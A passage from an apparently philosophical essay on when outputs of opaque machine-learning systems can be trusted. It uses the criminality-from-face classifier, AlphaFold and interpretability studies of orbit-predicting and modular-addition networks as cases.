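3. *The social construction of reliability*, which includes debate, replication, and checks on whether an output fits what the field already accepts.

In the book version, *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) replaces "algorithm" with "algorithmic system" to include the people and practices around the program. Both versions define reliability as a propensity. A reliable system *would* usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases nobody has tried yet. A track record is evidence of this propensity, but is not the same thing.

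Durán's favourite positive example is BenevolentAI, a system that connects diseases, genes and drugs in a large graph. In 2020 researchers used it to propose baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, as a treatment for COVID-19. The search method had worked well elsewhere (an indicator of the first type), and the graph incorporated accepted biology (an indicator of the second). Other doctors then warned that baricitinib might weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The debate that followed, an indicator of the third type, helped establish which patients should not receive the drug.

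### Justification by transparency

Durán contrasts his theory with justification by *transparency*. On that view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm reached it that way. One of his examples is LIME, a program that uses a simpler model to approximate another program's behavior near a single case. If the original program predicts flu, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

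As with MYCIN, a faithful account of how a program reached its answer does not necessarily explain why the answer is true. BenevolentAI's graph goes further by showing that baricitinib inhibits a protein that helps the virus enter cells, which is a reason to expect the drug to work. This kind of transparency helps because it reveals a domain principle, and most opaque networks reveal no such principle.

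### Two collections of photographs

Durán's bad case is a face classifier. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) contains the original study and a reply to its critics. Wu and Zhang collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. They labelled 730 of the men criminals and 1,126 non-criminals, and trained four kinds of program to tell the groups apart.

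The best classifier was a neural network. Wu and Zhang split the photographs into ten parts, trained the network on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The network classified 89.5% of the photographs correctly, whereas a program that always answered "non-criminal" would have been right 60.7% of the time. Its AUC was 0.954, so a randomly chosen photograph from the criminal group had about a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one from the other group. Durán mistakes the AUC for the share of photographs the network classified correctly.

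Police authorities had published 330 of the criminal photographs as pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400. Wu and Zhang collected the non-criminal photographs from the internet. Most were portraits that organisations such as estate agents and law firms had taken for their websites. Any difference between company portraits and police photographs would therefore help the network separate the two groups.

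Wu and Zhang knew that cameras and file formats could mislead a network, so they cropped every picture to the face and upper neck, converted it to grey, evened out the tones and removed traces of compression. When they added enough random noise to hide any signature of a particular camera, the network was still right 76.9% of the time. These precautions reduce the risk that the network was recognising cameras, but they don't control for how the men were posing. Critics thought they saw hints of a smile in the typical non-criminal faces. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only faces that looked "somewhat more relaxed". But a man posing for his firm's website has a reason to look relaxed, so posing could still explain the difference. They also acknowledged not controlling for social and economic status, and guessed that doing so would lower the accuracy.

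Wu and Zhang's main check was to assign the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random and repeat the whole experiment. Accuracy fell to 48%. They concluded that the original result was not due to overfitting, in which a program memorises its training examples instead of learning something that applies to new ones.

The check shows much less than this. When the labels are random, the training photographs contain no information about the labels of the test photographs, so every program will score about 50%, however badly it overfits. The check also cannot detect a difference between the sources. Suppose every police photograph had a white border. With the real labels, a program could score 100% by looking for the border, and with random labels it would drop to 50%, as a real detector of criminals would. A more useful control would have been to train the network to separate two groups of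 law-abiding men, one photographed for company websites and the other for government documents. If it had succeeded, Wu and Zhang would have known that it could tell the sources apart.

### What a held-out test guarantees

Some trust in test results does have a mathematical basis. Suppose a classifier makes errors on a certain share of *n* test cases. If its developers did not use those cases to build it, and if the test cases are independent random draws from the same source as future cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate is within

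√( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

of the share in the test. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69, and dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives about 0.014. If the classifier was wrong on 4% of the test, its developers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is between 2.6% and 5.4%.

The guarantee does not depend on how many weights the classifier has or on whether anyone understands it, and it uses no principle of medicine, criminology or any other field. For reliabilists this is close to ideal, because the evidence for an opaque system's next answer comes entirely from outside the computation. But the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source.

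In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) took 1,721 police photographs from an American government database and 1,721 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection that researchers use to test face recognition. They labelled the first group criminal and the second non-criminal, and trained a simple classifier on 60% of the pictures. It labelled 95.86% of the remaining pictures, about 1,377, correctly. The margin for a test of that size is 3.7 percentage points, so the error rate on further pictures from the same two collections should be below 8%.

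Bowyer and colleagues then gave the classifier 689 photographs from a third collection, FERET, whose subjects they expected to have few or no criminal convictions. It labelled 63% of them criminal. The mathematics covers only photographs from the original collections, so this result does not contradict it. Testing on ten million pictures from those collections would have shrunk the margin to less than 0.0005, but the classifier could still have done just as badly on FERET.

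Bowyer and colleagues designed this experiment to explain a study by Hashemi and Hall, who reported 97% accuracy. All of that study's "criminals" were scans of printed police photographs, and all its "non-criminals" were photographs of live people from five other collections. One of its authors later told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed to retract it. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any such study in which each label comes entirely from a different source. They suggest that a better experiment would compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph.

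### Why the output does not justify calling anyone a criminal

Even if Wu and Zhang's figures held for everyone in China, they would not justify suspecting a man the network had flagged. Wu and Zhang did the relevant calculation themselves in replying to their critics. They took the crime rate to be 0.36% and assumed that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men. Out of 100,000 men, 360 would be criminals, and the network would flag about 320 of them. It would also flag about 6,975 of the other 99,640, so a flagged man would have only a 4.4% chance of being a criminal. Wu and Zhang offered this calculation as reassurance, and they opposed any practical use of their method.

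The label "criminal" is also a problem. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of one man: before he ever thinks of crime, after he decides to commit one, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. A researcher who labels all five "criminal" must believe that people are born criminals and that their faces show it. Applying the label only from a later photograph onward implies that a decision, an act or a conviction changed the man's face. Who counts as a criminal also depends on which law applies. In the United States, someone who uses marijuana may be breaking federal law but not state law.

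Bowyer and colleagues conclude that no general method of this kind could work. This is convincing if the method is meant to detect guilt, but too strong if it is meant only to predict convictions. If police and courts treat people with certain faces more harshly, faces will help somewhat to predict who gets convicted. Bowyer and colleagues mention a study in which people who saw photographs from a single source picked out the convicted slightly better than chance. A network that used such a pattern would be detecting the courts' prejudice, and treating its output as evidence of guilt would repeat that prejudice.

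The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes a condition on knowledge called *sensitivity*, which requires that the person would not have believed the proposition if it had been false. If the network relies on how police portraits look, its outputs fail this condition, because it would still have called an innocent man a criminal if a clerk had put his portrait into the police file by mistake.

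Durán uses the case to argue that transparency would support Wu and Zhang's conclusion while computational reliabilism rejects it. This comparison is unfair to transparency because he counts the AUC as evidence from inside the algorithm. Anyone can calculate the AUC from the outputs and the correct labels without opening the network, so it is an indicator of his own first type. Looking inside the network might well have revealed the problem. Durán concedes in a footnote that an explanation of the network's output could show that it was ignoring the scientifically relevant features, and Bowyer and colleagues expect that such an explanation would be nonsensical enough to alert the developers.

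He says the classifier fails because, despite its good technical performance, it had no connection to what criminologists, psychologists and lawyers know. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". A reliabilist can fault the classifier without accepting this explanation, because its performance was never shown to be good on the people who matter, men whose photographs come from neither collection. But criminology and law explain why nobody should have expected it to be good. They also help researchers decide which test to run, which is harder than running it.

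### AlphaFold's blind test

Reliabilists would rather discuss AlphaFold, which Buijsman and Durán single out as a success story in *Epistemic Implications of Machine Learning Models in Science*. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

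Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the system in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. They trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes measured in laboratories, and on AlphaFold's own predictions for about 350,000 other sequences. Its input includes related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one is harmful unless the other changes to match. The developers also built some geometry into the network and penalised predictions with impossible bonds or overlapping atoms. But AlphaFold does not simulate folding, and nobody can use the laws of physics to derive a predicted shape from its weights.

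The best evidence for AlphaFold comes from CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not published, and give the competitors only the sequences. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2020 AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, and the next best method's was 2.8. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.)

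Jumper and colleagues report results for 87 protein domains, or folding units, from that competition. If each prediction simply passed or failed, the formula above would give a margin of about 0.15, more than ten times the margin for 10,000 cases. The blind test is still far better evidence of a system's propensity than a large test on photographs from two known collections. People other than the developers chose a varied set of proteins, the answers were not available to train on, and many of the targets had no close relative among the known structures.

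AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy by giving each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, which predicts how well the surrounding structure will agree with an experiment. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence, and scores below 50 often mark stretches of the chain that have no fixed shape. On more than 10,000 newer protein chains, the average score and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.76. A biologist can therefore ask how reliable AlphaFold is when its score is above 90, which is more useful than asking how reliable it is on average.

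The scores are also the output of an opaque network, so they need testing too. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions directly with data from X-ray experiments. Many predictions matched the data remarkably well, but some parts with very high confidence scores were wrong, either in detail or in how large sections of the protein fitted together. The paper recommends treating a prediction as a hypothesis.

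### Removing the pocket

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, and several similar programs predict how a protein fits together with other molecules, including small ones such as drugs. In published tests these programs often placed the small molecule correctly. This might be because they had learned something about the forces that hold molecules together, or had learned where molecules sit in similar proteins.

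Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*. One of their test cases was CDK2, an enzyme with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. In the enzyme's sequence, they replaced every amino acid lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest one. This removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place, but the programs kept placing ATP where it sits in the natural enzyme. They also replaced the same amino acids with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The predictions were still biased towards the original position, and in some of them atoms overlapped.

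This resembles the innocent man's photograph in the police file, because the programs gave the same answer after the researchers had removed what made it true. A defender of the programs could call the test unfair, since the user told them to place ATP somewhere and they could not answer that it does not bind. The altered proteins were also unlike anything in nature, and the researchers used physics rather than measurement to judge what should happen to them. This objection is partly right about the glycine test, since a weakly held molecule might still spend time in its old position. But it does not excuse overlapping atoms, which are impossible in any protein.

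Another study supports the same conclusion without using artificial proteins. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) collected about 2,600 measured structures of proteins with small molecules, released after the programs' training data ended. The programs did well when a new structure resembled one from training and much worse when it did not. The study covers only the programs available at the time and how well they place small molecules. AlphaFold 2's success with the shapes of single proteins still stands, but a biologist should not trust a program to place small molecules merely because it shares the AlphaFold name.

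### How finely to define the process

Reliabilists have to say which process they are judging, and any output can be seen as the product of many different processes. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. The classifier that Bowyer and colleagues built was about 96% accurate at sorting pictures from two particular collections, but it was useless for telling criminals from other people. If "the process" means running the classifier on one particular photograph, its reliability is either 0% or 100%, and every true output would count as justified.

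Buijsman asks the closely related question of what range of cases to use when measuring reliability. The range could include every actual use of the process, uses in merely possible situations, or some much smaller set. The choice matters for the altered CDK2 proteins, because the programs' mistakes on them hardly count if the range covers only natural proteins. But someone designing a new enzyme, or studying a mutation that makes a tumour resistant to a drug, works with altered proteins and would want the range to include them.

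A practical answer is to let the intended use set the range. A biologist who wants the shape of an ordinary bacterial protein can check how accurate AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions have been for such proteins. This seems good enough for many purposes, but it is not purely statistical. Galen's objection to the Empiricists applies here too, because the biologist has to decide which similarities matter.

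### Alvarado's three challenges

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) raises three difficulties for Durán's theory. One concerns the transmission of warrant, or how the merits of methods, experts and institutions pass to a particular output. The face classifier shows that they may not pass to it. Wu and Zhang's network had the same architecture as AlexNet, which already had an excellent record at recognising images, and they tested it by cross-validation, a respected method, but neither fact made its predictions of criminality more credible.

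Durán accepts that no indicator guarantees reliability and that the importance of each varies with context. He declines to explain what gives the indicators their power, but compares them to the reasons for trusting a microscope, such as the laws of optics used to build it, the skill of the observer and the judgement of other scientists. The comparison is helpful but supports Alvarado as much as Durán. Optics supports trust in a microscope because it explains how light from the specimen forms the image, while a good architecture has no comparable connection to whether a man has committed a crime.

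Alvarado also argues that features inside an artefact are indispensable to its reliability. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, partly agree. They think people can sometimes do without a full explanation of a system, but somebody needs basic information about its workings to know what errors to expect. They propose that developers give independent certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main components, how they interact, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Durán can accept this without giving up his theory, since his indicators already include the choice of architecture and the handling of data. But accepting it makes the contrast between his theory and transparency less sharp than his definitions suggest.

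The remaining challenge is what Alvarado calls error-related opacity. When an opaque system fails, its users may be unable to tell what went wrong, and therefore whether it will happen again. Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started the debate, raises a related objection. He argues that serious errors can destroy a system's standing even when they are too rare to change its success rate much. For example, a program that has always identified the right suspect might one day place an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

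*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Durán proposes conditions under which people should suspend, revise or override their trust in a system. One of his cases is the rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its first launch. The value for its horizontal velocity had exceeded 32,767, the largest number its guidance software could store for it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight.

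The reply works for Ariane 5 because engineers could read the code, find the missing check and add it. With a neural network, they may learn only after a failure that an indicator was missing, and still not know which one. For example, new attacks on KataGo followed each new defence. A reliabilist can answer that people can trust a network less on cases similar to the ones it got wrong, as they do with human experts. But this requires some idea of which cases are similar, and a single unexplained error does not provide it.

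### Users and stakes

Durán and Formanek treat reliability as a property of the computation. Schmidt and Blatt object that this cannot be right if the aim is to justify someone's belief, because the belief also depends on how the person interprets the output. Their example is a rescue robot that police might send into a suspected bomb laboratory. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a newcomer may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful.

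A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the robot labels objects correctly in 95% of clear rooms and 50% of smoky ones, and a fifth of the rooms are smoky. An untrained officer who believes every label will be right 86% of the time. A trained officer who ignores the labels in smoky rooms will form fewer beliefs, but 95% of them will be true. Both officers use the same robot, but only the trained officer's way of forming beliefs may be reliable enough for the job.

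Neither Goldman's formula nor Durán's includes a threshold for reliability. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes, and illustrate this with a well-known case from epistemology. Someone sees a long queue at the bank on a Friday and decides to come back on Saturday, because they remember that the bank is open then. If a late deposit would cost them a small fine, most people would say that this person knows the bank will be open. If it would be a disaster, the person seems not to know this until they have checked. Similarly, a robot's map of radiation may be reliable enough for a training exercise but not for deciding where to send people.

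Some philosophers deny that stakes affect what anyone knows. They can say that the person at the bank is equally justified in both cases but should act on the belief only in the first. This disagreement makes little difference to the police, who on either view need stronger evidence before they send anyone in. It matters more to the theory, because if Schmidt and Blatt are right, two people could use the same system in the same way and only one would have a justified belief.

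Schmidt and Blatt's emphasis on certifiers revives an old worry about relying on testimony. Most users cannot assess the indicators themselves, so they must trust institutions that can. These users are better placed than Plato's jurors, because certifiers work to public standards and other experts can expose their mistakes. But a certificate is only evidence that the system is reliable, which is itself only evidence that the output is true. A user who relies on the certificate is still far from knowing why the output is true.

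### Neither instrument nor expert

Scientists already rely on many things they do not personally understand, such as thermometers and the judgments of specialists in other fields. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that deep learning resembles both instruments and experts, but trust in it cannot rest on the same grounds as trust in either, so the principles that entitle scientists to rely on it are new.

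People can trust a mercury thermometer because its makers designed it using the fact that mercury expands in a regular way as it warms. No equally simple fact connects AlphaFold's weights to the shape of a protein. A crystallographer who proposes a shape can answer questions about it, admit which parts are guesswork and lose her reputation if she is careless. AlphaFold's confidence scores partly serve the same purpose as her admissions by indicating which parts of a prediction are less certain, but AlphaFold cannot defend a score when someone challenges it.

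A reliabilist might fairly reply that trust in an instrument need not start from theory. People used early thermometers before anyone had a good account of heat, and checked them against one another and against fixed points such as melting ice. But a thermometer measures one quantity that varies smoothly, so its users can infer a good deal about the temperatures in between from a few fixed points. We can't assume the same of proteins, because changing a single amino acid may leave the shape as it was or ruin it.

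### What theory adds to a track record

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan (2022) separates the good case from the bad one differently. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. A network that detects skin cancer from photographs has a strong link because doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is related to disease, while a network that infers sexual orientation from faces lacks a strong link.

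By this standard, Wu and Zhang's classifier has almost no link to its subject, while AlphaFold has a good one. Biologists had long known that a protein's sequence largely determines its shape and that positions in contact tend to evolve together. This knowledge does not tell them the shape of a particular protein, but it gives them reason to think that AlphaFold's input contains the information needed to predict it. No similar knowledge supports the idea that a person's face indicates whether they have been convicted of a crime.

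Principles therefore return to reliabilism as indicators. Durán's second type of indicator consists largely of theories, causal structures and expert knowledge, and principles also help researchers decide what to test. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill altered the pocket because physics implies that the contacts there hold ATP in place. Bowyer and colleagues tried a new collection of photographs because they knew a conviction should not depend on who took the picture.

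XPLAIN used the effects of potassium on the heart to explain why a particular patient needed less digitalis. The biologist instead uses the theory of evolution to argue that AlphaFold is probably reliable for a certain kind of protein, and then accepts the shape because AlphaFold predicted it. Her principles support trusting the system, but they don't explain why the protein folds as it does.

A strict reliabilist could object that principles are only a convenience even here, and in some settings this is true. Suppose an archive has a million scanned letters and wants a program to separate the typed from the handwritten. The archivists choose 10,000 letters at random, check the program's answers by eye and find that 1% are wrong. They can then be 95% confident that its error rate on the whole collection is below 2.4%. This inference requires no theory of handwriting, only the principles of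 probability and a truly random sample.

Unlike the archivists, scientists can seldom draw a random sample of the cases they want to predict. Nobody can sample the proteins that chemists will design next year, or measure the shapes of proteins that have never been made. A chemist with a new protein has to judge whether it is enough like the tested ones for AlphaFold's record to apply, and she can't decide that from the record alone. She can look for similar sequences, check which parts of the prediction have low confidence scores and consider whether the binding site contains anything that could hold the drug. If she is still in doubt after applying theory and the answer matters enough, she can measure the structure in the laboratory.

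## Planetary orbits and modular arithmetic: do networks find principles by themselves?

The chemist has to bring her own theory to AlphaFold's prediction. But a network might learn a theory during training that nobody gave it, and researchers who found that theory in the weights could use it to justify the network's answers. Two research groups looked for such theories in small networks, one trained on planetary orbits and the other on modular arithmetic, and got opposite results. The principles of both subjects are already known, so the researchers could tell whether a network had found them.

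### A network that predicts planets

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could use this to predict positions very accurately, but it didn't explain why planets follow ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained it with his laws of motion and a law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies as

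*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The same law explains the tides and the fall of an apple.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, would learn Newton's law by learning to predict orbits accurately. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in each record. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. At 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming the planets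 stand still.

Predicting planets' positions accurately does not show that a network has found Newton's law, because Kepler's ellipses give the same positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network on new tasks with only a few examples each. A few examples always fit many rules, so the rule a learner chooses reveals its *inductive bias*, meaning the kinds of rule it tends to learn. Someone who knows Newton's law would need very few examples to work out that a column of unlabelled numbers gives the force on a planet.

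In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues created 100 tasks in which the right answer was a simple function of these quantities, and trained a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each task. The copies gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for very similar ones. If they had relied on the Newtonian quantities, two orbits with nearly the same values would have received nearly the same answer across the tasks.

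The researchers also tested the network on force itself. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and trained it to fill in the rest, which it did badly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of predictions, which they called galaxies:

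| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | *F* ∝ (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | *F* ∝ cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and the formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 do not include distance. Those three also allow the force to vary only a little, because the cosine of any number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1. Under these formulas, the strongest pull in a galaxy could be at most 1.85 times the weakest.

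The search method did not cause the failure, because it recovered Newton's law all five times when Vafa and colleagues applied it to the predictions of a simple program. That program had the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases.

Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This is easy to misread, because all five formulas describe one trained network, and each sample is a random selection of 1,000 of its predictions. Probably no short formula fits the network's predictions well, so the search returned whichever formula fit each sample best. The formulas are good evidence that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but not that the network contains five laws.

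Missing information about mass does not explain the failure on our own solar system. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a star, so one can learn almost nothing about a planet's mass from a record of positions, and nobody could calculate the force without it. But for the solar system, the researchers had scaled the forces so that the largest in each record was 1. That removed the planet's mass from the problem and left only distance and direction, which can be worked out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where one can work out how heavy each body is from how the two move. The formula for that network's predictions was *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which is also wrong.

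A better objection is that the network may have found some other principle. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a theory that researchers specify in advance. A network that described each orbit by the size, shape and tilt of its ellipse, as Kepler might have, could do poorly on tasks built from Newton's quantities. It would then capture where planets go but not why, like someone who infers that the planets are near from the fact that they do not twinkle.

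Vafa and colleagues found a clue to how such a network can predict so well by studying Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares. They trained several networks on lists of moves, and over 99% of the networks' top predictions for the next move were legal. When they trained one of these networks further to predict the state of the board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it predicted frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Its original training was only to predict moves, which doesn't require distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves. The orbit network was likewise trained only to predict the planets' positions.

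People can help a network learn the law of gravitation by building part of the theory into it. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues designed a network around Newton's laws of motion, trained it on orbits, and recovered his law of gravitation from it.

### A network that adds on a circle

The other experiment comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), an early classic of *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and internal activity which procedure it follows. The experiment studied modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. In addition modulo 113, the count starts again at 113, so 60 + 80 gives 140 − 113 = 27.

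Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answer for every pair in its training set but failed on most others, which means it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues examined the weights afterwards and found the following procedure:

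1. *Turn each number into an angle.* The network represents the number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. This places the 113 numbers evenly around a circle. The whole number *k* sets how large a step around the circle each increase of 1 makes.
2. *Add the angles.* The network multiplies and combines the values for *a* and *b* according to two identities from school trigonometry:
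 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. *Compare the result with every possible answer.* For each *c* from 0 to 112, the network computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), using a similar identity. This score is 1 if *c* is the right answer and lower otherwise.
4. *Repeat with other values of* k *and add up the scores.* The network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It gives the answer with the highest total.

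For 60 + 80 with *k* = 14, the number 60 maps to an angle of 156.1° and 80 to 328.1°. The first identity gives (−0.914 × 0.849) − (0.405 × −0.528) = −0.563, the cosine of 124.2°. The number 27 also maps to 124.2°, so its score is 1.

The network needs more than one value of *k* because a single circle leaves some wrong answers almost tied with the right one. With *k* = 14, the number 35 sits only about 3° from 27. This table gives the scores for three possible answers, counting all five values of *k* equally:

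| *k* | Score for 27 | Score for 28 | Score for 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1.000 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1.000 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5.000 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

The procedure is provably correct for every pair of numbers, by a principle that nobody had given the network. A cosine reaches 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime and does not divide any of these values of *k*, that happens only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, that is, when *c* is the right answer.

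### How the researchers checked

Researchers can find a pattern in almost anything if they look long enough, so the evidence that the network uses this procedure matters as much as the procedure itself. Some of this evidence is descriptive. The circle can be divided in 56 ways, one for each possible value of *k*, but the network's representation of its input makes significant use of only six, and its later layers use five. Most neurons, the network's smallest calculating units, respond to a single value of *k*.

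Nanda and colleagues also compared the network's outputs with the formula. For every pair of inputs, the network gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers, which makes about 1.44 million scores. A sum of five cosines, with five adjustable coefficients, accounted for 95% of the variation in them. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with this formula, the network's error went down, which suggests that the remaining 5% was mostly noise.

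The strongest evidence comes from interventions. The network's performance fell to the level of guessing when the researchers removed the five key frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. This would not have happened if the five frequencies merely accompanied the real computation.

In the same analysis, Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network relied on the key frequencies. They found that it first memorised the examples, then gradually built the general procedure while keeping the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. The jump in accuracy came during this last phase. For a while, then, the network contained a correct procedure but still did badly on new pairs, and no one could have seen this from its record alone.

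Such checks matter because some methods for interpreting networks produce false explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the standard statistical analysis had produced a false positive. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

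### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong and colleagues soon found that changing the training settings could make a similar network learn a different procedure for modular addition, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Zhong and colleagues named the new procedure the *pizza* and the original the *clock*.

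A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint of the straight line between *a* and *b* instead of adding their angles. The direction from the centre to this midpoint is either halfway between the two numbers or directly opposite, so it carries information about their sum. But when *a* and *b* are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak. Pizza and clock networks can therefore give the same answer to every sum but be least certain about different ones. Zhong and colleagues found both procedures in a single network.

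Researchers had hoped networks would converge on one method for a whole family of problems. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the idea of rotation from modular addition to other operations, such as combining rearrangements of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained in the same way on rearrangements and found that the networks used a different method.

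McCracken and colleagues argue that all these procedures are versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets. This does not work exactly for 113, which is prime, but networks do something similar. Each value of *k* favours a set of answers, and only the right answer is in all the sets. In the table above, *k* = 14 cannot separate 27 from 35, but *k* = 35 rules out 35.

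McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and several other kinds, with one to four layers. They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks roughly fitted this prediction.

So whether two networks have found the same principle depends on how abstractly one describes it. The abstract description is enough to explain why all these networks give the right answers, but to predict which sums a particular network will have trouble with, one must know whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. Reliabilists face a similar choice when they decide how finely to define a process.

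### What it takes to find a principle

The opposite results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the two groups tested for different things. The minimum requirement is that a network's outputs conform to the principle. Both networks meet it, but this doesn't show that either has found the principle, since the planets' motions also conform to Newton's law without the planets having any knowledge of it.

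One could require instead that the network encode the principle and use it to produce its answers. Nanda and colleagues showed this for the addition network. Vafa and colleagues did not test this for the orbit network. They studied how it behaved on new tasks because the insides of large networks are hard to interpret and an account of them may fail to predict what the network does with new data. The weights could contain some trace of Newton's law that does not affect how the network performs on those tasks.

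The strictest requirement is that the network can state the principle or apply it to new problems. The orbit network failed to apply it. The addition network could hardly be tested on this, because it accepts only two numbers from 0 to 112 and so cannot add three numbers or work modulo 97. A child who understands clocks could do both after a brief explanation.

A model that can state a principle can't necessarily apply it either. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force on it at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other times were poor, although their training texts included a great deal of physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and these models are now more than a year old.

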